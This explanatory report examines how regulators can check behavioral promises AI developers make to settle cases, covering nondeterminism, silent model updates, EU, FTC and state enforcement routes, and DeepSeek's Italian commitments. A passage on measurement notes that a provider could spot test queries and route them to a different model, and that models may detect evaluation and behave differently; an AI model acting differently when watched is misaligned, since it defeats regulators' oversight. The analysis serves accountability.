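# Verifying behavioral commitments that AI companies offer to settle regulatory cases

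## What is a negotiated remedy, and why are promises about AI behavior hard to check?

A negotiated remedy is a binding change of conduct that a company agrees to so that a regulator or court will close a case against it. The US Department of Justice obtained its first in 1906. Of the 130 jurisdictions with antitrust laws, 86 percent now allow negotiated remedies, according to the OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), a background note for competition officials. AI companies have begun to agree to them too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ended an Italian case about its chatbot's false statements by making promises. The exchange is much the same everywhere, but its legal form varies. A European authority usually issues a commitment decision, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a consent order, and a court a consent judgment.

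### The bargain

Competition law has the longest written record of this exchange. Investigators tell a company what worries them, and the company offers to change something. In the European Union, the regulator then publishes a summary of the offer and gives competitors and customers at least a month to comment. The company may improve its offer in response. If the regulator is satisfied, it makes the promises binding and stops investigating. The American version is similar. According to the FTC (2025), a company signs a consent agreement "without admitting liability" and gives up its right to judicial review, and the agency normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final.

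The company's main gain is avoiding an official finding that it broke the law. Besides protecting its reputation, this means that customers and rivals who want damages cannot rely on such a finding, and that the company does not count as a repeat offender if the same problem recurs. It often avoids a fine as well. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, cannot accept promises when it intends to impose a fine, though the OECD notes that agencies in some other countries can do both.

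The regulator gets a change of conduct without having to prove a violation. The evidence that it also gets the change faster is mixed. Officials usually say that it does, and the European Union's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016) argues the same, but also acknowledges that long negotiations can use up the time saved. Two studies from 2014 that the OECD cites found that EU commitment decisions took on average 15 percent longer than infringement decisions. The better-supported advantage is that companies seldom go to court over promises they wrote themselves. Between 2004 and 2016 the European Commission made 57 antitrust decisions outside cartel cases, and 35 of them were commitment decisions. Six of the 35 were challenged in court, only two of them by the companies concerned.

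A company knows its own business far better than any regulator does, and the OECD warns that firms may exploit this to get regulators to accept promises that benefit the firms more than the market. How much this matters depends on how easily an outsider can tell whether the company has kept its promises.

### Promises that anyone can see kept

In December 2025 the FTC settled its objections to Boeing's purchase of Spirit, a maker of fuselages and wings. The FTC's proposed order required Boeing to sell Spirit's business in Subang, Malaysia, to a named buyer. The sale is easy to verify because the buyer either owns the plant or doesn't, and the buyer will be the first to complain if Boeing fails to hand it over. The final order, which the FTC (2026) announced in February, also requires Boeing and Spirit to keep supplying competing contractors on military aircraft programs. A single check can't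 confirm that they are doing so, because deliveries can slow and terms can worsen gradually, and Boeing has to file compliance reports.

A published price is nearly as easy to check as a sale. According to the European Commission's September 2025 press release, *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, Microsoft must offer its office software suites without the Teams chat program at a reduced price. Microsoft has told its business partners that the commitments fix the size of the price gap, which anyone who has both prices can check by subtracting one from the other.

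The OECD contrasts selling an asset, which happens once and needs little monitoring afterwards, with a promise about conduct, which needs monitoring for as long as it lasts, often because it obliges a firm to act against its own interest. Competition lawyers call every promise about conduct "behavioural". For AI, the term "behavioral commitment" has a narrower meaning. It is a promise about what an AI system will or will not do, or about steps meant to change what it does. The company making the promise does not write the system's outputs and does not read most of them.

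### Disclosure, process and outcome

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a consumer regulator objects that the chatbot sometimes invents doses. (An output that states false or invented information as fact is called a hallucination.) The company could offer three kinds of promise.

A disclosure commitment is a promise to tell users something. Here the company might promise to show a line under the chat box saying "Answers may be wrong. Check every dose with a pharmacist." An official with a phone can verify this in a minute, and can check the other languages and the mobile app in an afternoon. This type of promise is the easiest to check, but it may also have the least effect. The OECD cites a 2015 study by Hyman of the labels on Google's search results, which found that few users noticed them and that far more explicit labels barely helped.

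Under a process commitment, the company promises to do certain work. It might agree that before each release, two pharmacists will review the chatbot's answers to 500 questions about doses and engineers will deal with the errors. To check this, the official needs the company's internal records and a way to tell a careful review from a hasty one. Even if the company does everything it promised, the chatbot may still invent doses.

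An outcome commitment closes that gap by setting a limit on a measured result, such as a promise that no more than 2 percent of the chatbot's answers about doses will state a false dose. This kind of commitment addresses the harm directly, but it is much the hardest to verify. The official needs an agreed definition of "false dose", a sample of answers, someone competent to mark them, and a reason to think that the sample resembles what users will see next month. Complaints also help less than usual. The OECD notes that agencies can expect other firms in the market to report breaches of some remedies, and a rival certainly notices when its supplies stop arriving. But a patient who receives a wrong dose may never find out. Even if the patient does report it, one wrong dose doesn't prove a breach, because the commitment allows up to 2 percent of answers to be wrong.

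The ranking has exceptions. Anyone with an account can ask the chatbot about doses, whereas outsiders need the company's help to watch the pharmacists at work. But good records can largely establish whether the review took place, while a thousand answers show only a little of what the chatbot does across millions of conversations.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the difficulty lies in how a chatbot produces text. The language model inside it writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. With z_i as the score of token i and T as the temperature, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*,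 write the probability as

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88 percent at 0.5, and almost always when the temperature is close to zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at 0.7, an ordinary setting, two small, older models gave a new answer almost every time a prompt was repeated.

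Answers can vary even with the temperature set to zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can alter the order of the additions. The token scores for one person's request can therefore shift slightly with how busy the service is. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens nearly tie, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In the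 Feynman test, all 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Thinking Machines also showed that software that fixes the order of the additions, whatever the load, made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. A regulator could use such software to replay a disputed answer exactly. It would not make the chatbot consistent in a way users would care about, because they word the same question differently. In the drift tests, small changes to the prompt at temperature zero raised the number of distinct answers from about 24 percent of runs to 57 percent for GPT-4o mini, one of the two models.

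A model's success rate can be steadier across runs than its individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, on the same task of writing test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96 percent each time, although the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements. This is one small experiment, but it suggests why an outcome commitment has to name a rate. It also shows why a spot check is weak evidence. If a question draws a false dose one time in fifty, a single check will miss the problem 98 percent of the time.

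### The system behind the chat box

Users interact with a system in which the company has combined the model with standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some inputs or outputs, and tools such as web search. A change to any of these can change the answers. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that runs on the social network X malfunctioned three times because of changes to its system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Answers can also depend on which provider runs the model. Many firms sell access to the same models, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists undocumented settings and default system prompts among the ways that even honest providers alter a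 model's outputs.

A workable definition of a model update therefore has to cover any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its connected tools that can alter its outputs. Such changes are common, and outsiders rarely hear of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (the addresses customers' programs use to reach a model) run by ten providers, and tracked the probabilities of the first token returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers and none at OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, but the threshold for flagging them was strict, since a shift had to exceed the endpoint's recent average by at least twelve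 standard deviations.

Even the company may not know that it has broken an outcome commitment. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' responses in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A chatbot's behavior is also harder to check than a public price list because its answers appear in private conversations. Many of these conversations are long, with each reply depending on what came before, and they often concern things people would not want an official to read.

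### Four problems

The OECD notes that Britain's competition authority does not accept commitments when compliance would be difficult to ascertain. For a promise about AI behavior to meet that standard, the behavior would have to be defined and measured, the measurement would have to stay valid after updates, and the system would have to behave in use as it does in tests.

The European Union requires commitments to be "unambiguous and self-executing", where "self-executing" means that they can be carried out without an outsider's cooperation. The Commission should also refuse a commitment that only promises to obey the law, since the law applies anyway. "Our chatbot will not mislead users" is close to such a promise. "No false doses" is better, but it doesn't specify whether the correct adult dose counts as false when a parent is asking about a child.

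Measurement starts with a test set, the inputs used to judge the system. Someone has to choose the questions, decide how many times to repeat each one because answers vary, and settle who will grade the answers. Clear textbook questions may produce a very different error rate from the misspelled, half-explained questions that worried people type.

A test result can become outdated when the provider updates the model. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the provider will keep serving the same model. Hourly monitoring with Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices they used, so a regulator could afford to learn when to test again. The regulator would not learn whether the doses had become more or less reliable, because the method detects that a model has changed but not how. The method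 also needs probabilities that only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned on request.

The last problem is that test results may not show how the AI behaves in ordinary use, and this would remain even if the other three problems were solved. Test questions can look unlike ordinary traffic, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could spot them and send them to a different model from the one that serves everyone else. This is a possibility, not a documented case. Even if the provider is honest, a model may detect signs that it is probably being tested and respond differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A regulator can try to make its tests indistinguishable from real use, or it can ask to see real conversations, but those are private.

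## Which laws make such promises binding, and what does breaking one cost?

A test that catches a chatbot breaking its developer's promise is useful only if the breach has consequences, and those depend on the law behind the promise. In the European Union, a company can bind itself under competition law, the AI Act, or the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines. In the United States, companies usually bind themselves through an FTC consent order or a settlement with a state attorney general that a court enters as a judgment. Companies can also make commitments under national consumer law, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

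Under most of these instruments, an authority can seek a penalty for a broken promise without proving the violation that started the case. The dispute is then only about whether the company kept its promise. The AI Act may be an exception.

### EU competition commitments

Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law for antitrust, is the oldest of the three European routes, and the DSA's drafters borrowed heavily from it. The company makes its offer after the Commission has set out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, and the public then has at least a month to comment. In its decision, the Commission concludes only that there are "no longer grounds for action", and it can set how long the promises last. Microsoft's promises about Teams run for seven years, or ten where they concern interoperability and data portability.

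The Commission can reopen the case if the facts behind its decision change materially, if the company breaches its commitments, or if the company gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A model update might count as a material change, but only if the decision rested on facts about the earlier model. If the Commission never recorded which version it tested and how that version performed, it will struggle to show a material change.

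The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for breaking a commitment. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. Actual fines can be far lower. In 2013 Microsoft paid €561 million, about 1 percent of its turnover, for failing to offer millions of Windows users the choice of web browser it had promised in 2009.

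The Commission has wide freedom in which commitments it accepts. In the leading case, *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), De Beers had long bought rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer, and offered to phase out the purchases and stop them from 2009. Alrosa objected that a complete ban went further than the problem required. A lower EU court agreed in 2007, but the Court of Justice reversed the decision. It held that an order to change conduct after the Commission finds a violation has to be proportionate to that violation, while for voluntary commitments the Commission only has to check that they meet its concerns and that the company hasn't offered a less onerous option that would also meet them. The judges reasoned that companies offering commitments knowingly accept concessions that may go beyond what the Commission could impose.

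This leniency matters for outcome commitments. A regulator that tried to impose a 2 percent limit on false doses would have to defend the figure, and few laws contain such a number. A company can simply offer one. The drawback is that nobody then has to show that 2 percent is the right limit or that the agreed measurement captures the harm.

The Court has since protected third parties somewhat better. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), it annulled a decision that made the film studio Paramount's promises binding, because they undercut a French broadcaster's rights under its contract with Paramount. An AI developer could face the same objection if its promise would remove features that business customers have already paid for.

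### An access order that rivals can check

The Commission is also using competition law in a dispute over AI assistants, though so far by order, not by agreement. In October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that barred rival general-purpose assistants from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) named ChatGPT, Perplexity and two smaller services, Luzia and Poke, among the assistants that had been available on WhatsApp. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission provisionally considered equivalent to the ban.

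In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp. The order is an interim measure, which preserves competition while an investigation continues. Such a measure requires an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order is only the second of its kind under Regulation 1/2003, and it can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Breaching it carries the same maximum fines and daily payments as breaking a commitment.

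Each rival can check compliance with this order from its own account, by seeing whether its assistant reaches WhatsApp users and whether Meta charges for the connection. Compliance is judged against terms the rivals had already used, so Meta could not satisfy the order by granting access at a prohibitive price. If Meta had instead promised that Meta AI would describe competing assistants fairly, rivals could collect answers they disliked, but to show a breach they would first have to agree with Meta on what a fair description is and how often an unfair one may appear.

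### Digital Services Act commitments

Under Article 71 of the DSA, the provider also makes the offer, but only after the Commission has opened proceedings against it. This option is available to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Unlike competition law, the DSA does not require the Commission to consult the public on the offer, so rivals, researchers and users have no guaranteed chance to point out that a promise can't be tested.

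The Commission can make commitments binding without a final finding of a breach. It must judge whether they would ensure compliance with the DSA, and it must give reasons if it rejects them as inadequate. Article 71 sets no minimum or maximum duration. The grounds for reopening a case match those in competition law. If a provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

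Article 72 helps the Commission check compliance after a settlement. The Commission can order a provider to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep the documents needed to judge compliance. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. These powers cover compliance with the DSA generally, so the Commission doesn't have to negotiate for them in each settlement. It can still agree on extra supervision, as it did in 2025 when AliExpress's commitments included a monitoring trustee.

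The commitments accepted so far concern how platforms work, not what a chatbot produces. The European Commission's list of DSA actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows two commitment decisions for TikTok and one for AliExpress. The Commission accepted Meta's commitments later that month. Facebook and Instagram have four months from 30 November to put them into practice, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

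An official with an account can easily check most of what Meta promised. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 previously needed. People who appeal against a moderation decision will get a text box to explain why and will be able to attach up to three files. Meta also promised to remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting a post, and to drop unnecessary requirements. Whether Meta has kept these two promises is more open to dispute. None of the commitments requires Meta to decide reports or appeals correctly, which would be much closer to an outcome commitment on an AI system.

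Even visible promises can take a long time to secure. Meta's commitments became binding 31 months after the Commission opened its proceedings, which also covered other issues. A 2024 case about the TikTok Lite app took 105 days and ended with a very simple commitment to withdraw a program that rewarded people for using the app.

### ChatGPT and Grok under the DSA

No standalone chatbot could make these promises until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the service had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March, more than three times the threshold. The Commission explains in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a hybrid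 service that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, on physical and mental well-being and on elections. A promise about false doses could count as a measure to reduce a risk to users' health. The DSA sets no acceptable error rate, so a numerical limit would add to what the law already requires. But OpenAI cannot offer commitments under Article 71 until the Commission opens proceedings against ChatGPT, which it has not done.

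Grok came under the DSA differently, as part of X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the investigation covers whether X identified and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including sexualized images and possible child sexual abuse material, and whether it carried out a risk assessment before deploying the features.

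That case has produced no commitments on Grok. As of 6 November, the Commission's list showed neither commitments nor preliminary findings on Grok, and a commentary of 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), treats the investigation as open. The Commission did approve an action plan from X in July 2026, but it concerns transparency and researchers' access to data, not Grok's images (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had already fined X €120 million over those issues in December 2025. Such an action plan repairs a breach that the Commission has found, whereas a commitment avoids such a finding.

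If X offers commitments, the parties will have to agree which variants of Grok those commitments cover. Vergnolle found that the chatbot comes in three variants. A promise confined to the Grok button on X might leave the same image generator available in a separate app. Vergnolle also argues that X should have included Grok in its annual risk reports, because the chatbot is either part of X's own service or a related system. None of X's three reports mentioned it, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

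An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, so a promise that Grok will not undress people would now come close to a promise to obey the law. The Commission should refuse such a promise. X would have to offer something more specific, such as a tested limit on how often the filters fail.

### AI Act commitments on systemic risk

Lawmakers designed only one of these routes for AI models, Article 93 of the AI Act. It is open only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer can offer measures to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. The Act presumes systemic risk in the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent.

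The developer must make the offer during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models. The text on the Commission's *Article 93* page, consolidated in July 2026, contains no mention of public consultation or duration. It also does not require the Commission to find a violation or test the model first. By contrast, the Commission can request risk-reducing measures on its own initiative only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A company that makes an early offer could therefore end its case before anyone outside the company has measured the behavior it promises to improve.

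According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The office has no separate power to test whether a company is keeping its Article 93 commitments, but since those commitments must address systemic risk, its power to investigate such risks should usually cover them.

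The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), provide for unusually deep access. They cover a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and to inspect and change the system's internal state during an interaction. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' activity. This makes it harder for a dishonest developer to spot test questions and treat them differently, though the model itself could still detect that it is being tested.

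After closing proceedings that could have led to a fine, the Commission may reopen them under the same regulation if the company breaks binding commitments, if the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground suits AI better than a general reference to changed facts because it concerns what an update does. Many updates will still fall outside it. For example, a new version could give worse answers about medicines without changing any risk large enough to count as systemic under the AI Act.

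The penalty for breaking a commitment is less certain under the AI Act than under the DSA. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The wording reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines for conduct that includes infringing the Act, withholding information or access, and failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". It does not explicitly mention broken commitments. The Commission could argue that a measure the company volunteered counts as a requested one once a Commission decision makes it binding. If that argument fails, the Commission can reopen the case and fine the company for an underlying infringement, which it would have to prove, or it can formally request the promised measure and fine the company for refusing. No court has ruled on this.

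Companies gain little by dragging out negotiations. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and by early December it had announced no Article 93 commitments. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect shortly before, did not change Articles 92 and 93. But it expanded the AI Office's role, which now includes supervising AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms or search engines, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT and the version of Grok inside X both qualify. The Commission will therefore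 often be able to choose between the DSA and the AI Act. For a promise about everyday answers, the DSA has a broader list of risks and a clearer penalty.

### FTC consent orders

In the United States, FTC staff negotiate the text with the company, and the commissioners vote on it before and after thirty days of public comment. They need only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and that acting would serve the public interest, a low threshold comparable to the preliminary assessment in Europe.

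FTC consumer protection orders normally last twenty years, and if the government sues over a violation in that time, the twenty years usually start again. The FTC can reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed or when the public interest requires it, and the company can ask it to do so. In December 2025 the FTC used this power to cancel its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

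The FTC cannot itself fine a company for breaking a consent order. The government must sue in federal court, which can impose a civil penalty for each violation. The maximum was $53,088 per violation after the January 2025 adjustment. If a company continuously fails to obey, each day counts as a separate violation. Penalties can become very large when many people are affected. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Courts can also order the company to change its conduct.

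### State settlements entered by courts

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. They commonly negotiate with a company and then ask a state court to enter the agreement as a consent judgment, often on the day they file the complaint. Meta, for example, agreed to one in 2026. States generally do not have to invite public comment, and the judge usually approves the agreement without deciding whether the company did anything wrong. The agreement sets how long it lasts, which varies widely. When several states settle together, each may file a separate judgment in its own court, so different judges can interpret the same promise.

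The court can later modify its judgment. In federal court, a party requesting this must show a significant change in facts or law, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), and many state courts apply similar tests. Replacing a chatbot's underlying model could qualify, though a judge may be less sympathetic if the company could foresee the replacement when it signed.

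If a company disobeys the judgment, a judge can hold it in contempt and impose escalating payments until it complies. Some states add fixed penalties. California allows up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction issued under its unfair competition law, and counts each day of continuing conduct as a separate violation. Vague promises weaken the threat of contempt. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that civil contempt is inappropriate when there is "fair ground of doubt" that the conduct was wrongful. A developer that promised "reasonable steps to prevent misleading answers" could often raise such a doubt.

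Many states also accept a less formal agreement, often called an assurance of voluntary compliance. In some states, breaking one is initial evidence that the company violated consumer law, rather than contempt of court. The company can then try to rebut that evidence.

### The penalties compared

| Instrument | Offer and consultation | What the authority must find | Duration | Grounds for reopening | Penalty for breach |
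|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law, Article 9 | Company offers; at least one month of public comment | Preliminary concerns | Set in the decision | Changed facts, breach, bad information | Up to 10% of turnover, plus daily payments |
| DSA, Article 71 | Company offers during proceedings; no required consultation | That the promises would ensure compliance | No limit in the law | Changed facts, breach, bad information | Up to 6% of turnover, plus daily payments |
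| AI Act, Article 93 | Developer offers during structured dialogue; no required consultation | That the measures address a systemic risk | No limit in the law | Breach, bad information, changed systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, but unclear for commitments |
| FTC consent order | Negotiated; 30 days of public comment | Reason to believe the law was broken | Usually 20 years | Changed facts or law, public interest | Up to $53,088 per violation or per day |
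| State consent judgment | Negotiated; usually no public comment | Usually no finding; a judge approves | Set in the judgment | Changed circumstances, decided by the court | Contempt, plus state penalties |

Maximum fines in Europe depend on a company's turnover, while American maximums depend on the number of violations. A chatbot developer with a turnover of 10 billion, in euros or dollars, could be fined up to €1 billion under competition law, €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act. Competition law and the DSA also allow daily payments of up to about €1.4 million a day. For violating an FTC order for a full year, the developer would face a maximum penalty of $19.4 million if the court counted each day as a violation. If the court counted each false dose instead, the maximum for 100,000 of them would be $5.3 billion.

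Whether a court counts violations by answer or by day depends largely on how the promise is worded. If a developer promises that "the chatbot will not state a false dose," every wrong answer is a possible violation. No developer could safely sign that, since chatbots make some mistakes. A developer might be able to keep a promise that "no more than 2 percent of answers will state a false dose." No single answer would break that order, so the government would probably have to count the days on which the rate was too high, and it would need a measurement for each period it wanted to penalize.

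## What have AI companies promised so far?

No company in the eight settlements below agreed to anything like a 2 percent limit on false answers. DeepSeek came closest by promising the Italian consumer authority that its models would hallucinate less, but it didn't say by how much.

### DeepSeek's warnings

In April 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), opened a case against two DeepSeek companies, alleging that they did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot can hallucinate. DeepSeek showed a notice under the chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both were in English, even for people who wrote in Italian. The case concerned only the warnings, not how often the chatbot hallucinated, and this narrow scope shaped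 the settlement.

DeepSeek has no offices outside China and did not answer the authority's first letter, according to its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form that sets out its promises. The company began to cooperate after the authority published a notice of the case in its bulletin in June. It filed an offer in September, attended a hearing and revised the offer twice. The authority accepted the final version on 16 December and closed the case without finding an infringement (AGCM, 2025). Italian law allows this unless the practice is manifestly unfair and serious.

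Most of the package concerns disclosure. DeepSeek promised a permanent line in Italian under the chat box, which translates as "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." The same warning appears on the registration page, and a shorter one appears in answers on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use, including the part about hallucinations, and to link to them from the permanent line. The authority noted that this would be the first national version of the site.

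DeepSeek attached screenshots showing where each element would go, so an official can compare them with the live site. The official also needs to know what triggers each element. The warnings appear in Italian when the user writes in Italian, but the terms of use appear in Italian when the user's IP address is in Italy. Someone writing in Italian from Zurich should therefore see an Italian warning that links to English terms.

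DeepSeek's commitment to include a warning in sensitive answers is hard to check. Its software has to recognize that a question is about a sensitive field before it can add the warning, and DeepSeek gave medicine, law and money as examples. The software will sometimes miss such a question, perhaps when a parent describes a child's rash in dialect, and DeepSeek did not say how often this may happen. An official could ask 200 medical questions and count the missing warnings, but would have no agreed figure to compare the count with.

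### DeepSeek's promise to hallucinate less

In the last part of the package, DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations in the models themselves at three stages. During pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text, DeepSeek filters out low-quality material, reasoning that a model trained on unreliable information will inevitably give wrong answers. During post-training, which adjusts how the trained model responds, DeepSeek uses specially written pairs of questions and answers and a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can steer the chatbot toward high-scoring ones. The reward model is supposed to penalize hallucinations. In the third stage, when people are using the chatbot, it can search the web for current information, and the search system favors authoritative sources.

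These are all sensible ways to reduce hallucinations, but neither the form nor the decision gives an outsider a way to tell whether they have worked. DeepSeek listed four types of hallucination it would reduce ("search", "rewriting", "legal" and "behavioral") and defined none of them. It did not state how often its models were hallucinating when it signed, what metric and test set it would use, or what target it would meet. If an internal test showed errors falling from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, DeepSeek could say that it had kept its commitment. If its next model invented fewer court rulings but more web sources, nobody could say whether it had complied.

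The two documents differ on what should fall. AGCM describes the aim as fewer hallucinations "on average in absolute value", while DeepSeek refers to a hallucination rate. If the chatbot gains users, the number of hallucinations can rise while the rate drops. A testable commitment would at least specify a set of questions, a starting rate and a lower rate to reach by a certain date.

DeepSeek may already have been keeping much of the promise when it made it, apart from some new staff training and related work. The company wrote that it "has built" question-and-answer pairs, "has optimized" its reward model and "has equipped" the chatbot with live search. It described data filtering in the present tense, as its existing approach. The authority's summary puts the filtering and the post-training in the future tense, which makes them sound newer than they are. The clearly new parts are a series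 of workshops to teach staff Italian consumer law, followed by more question-and-answer pairs aimed at hallucinations that could breach that law.

Live search also works only if the user switches it on. AGCM stressed this in a dispute with AGCom, the communications regulator that enforces the DSA in Italy. AGCom had refused to give an opinion on the case because it considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine and therefore its own responsibility. AGCM replied that search is optional and that many questions don't lead to a web search even when it is on. Its officials showed that the chatbot can answer without searching by asking it how it was feeling and asking it to explain Pythagoras' theorem. Live search therefore can't prevent hallucinations in answers that the model writes from memory. The decision quotes no other questions to DeepSeek, and the officials didn't use these two to look for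 errors.

AGCom reserved the right to act under the DSA. Its view looks stronger now that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

The Italian authority, AGCM, could have closed the case without the technical promise, because it found the disclosures sufficient "in themselves" to meet its objection. It welcomed the work on hallucinations as an extra, calling it an experiment in the self-correction of AI models and acknowledging that current technology cannot eliminate the problem. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reads the decision as favoring a combination of warnings and technical improvements, which fairly describes the authority's tone. But because the disclosures alone were enough to settle the case, AGCM had little reason to insist on a numerical target.

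All the promises are binding, including the technical one. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, outsiders could do part of the measuring that the settlement leaves out. A researcher could download one version from before the decision and one from after it, ask both the same questions and compare their error rates. The result would be approximate, since the models on DeepSeek's website run with their own instructions and search tools. It also wouldn't establish a breach, because no one has agreed on what result would count as one.

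### Reports and penalties

DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision to carry out its promises. In its form, it promised to file compliance reports within the same period on the warnings, the staff training and the work on hallucinations. The authority also ordered DeepSeek to confirm, within 120 days of being notified of the decision (by about mid-April 2026), that it had put the commitments into effect. The decision requires DeepSeek to inform the authority but not to publish anything.

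The commitments last indefinitely, but neither document provides for a second round of reports. This matters little for the banner, which anyone can check on the website in 2028. It matters a great deal for the models, because a report from early 2026 can describe only how DeepSeek filtered data for the models it had then.

The authority can reopen the case if the company breaches its commitments, the facts change or the company supplied bad information, which are essentially the same grounds as in EU competition law. Breaking the commitments carries a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and for repeated breaches the authority can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. Unlike the maximum fine under the DSA, this one doesn't increase with the size of the company. The fine may also be hard to collect from a company with no presence in Europe.

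### Mistral and NOVA AI

Two more Italian cases ended in commitments, none of them about hallucination rates. Mistral, a French developer, argued that everyone knows AI models hallucinate, that its help center had a page on the subject, and that it had not actively offered its chatbot, Le Chat, in Italy until 29 May 2025. It still offered commitments, which AGCM accepted on 17 February 2026 (AGCM, 2026).

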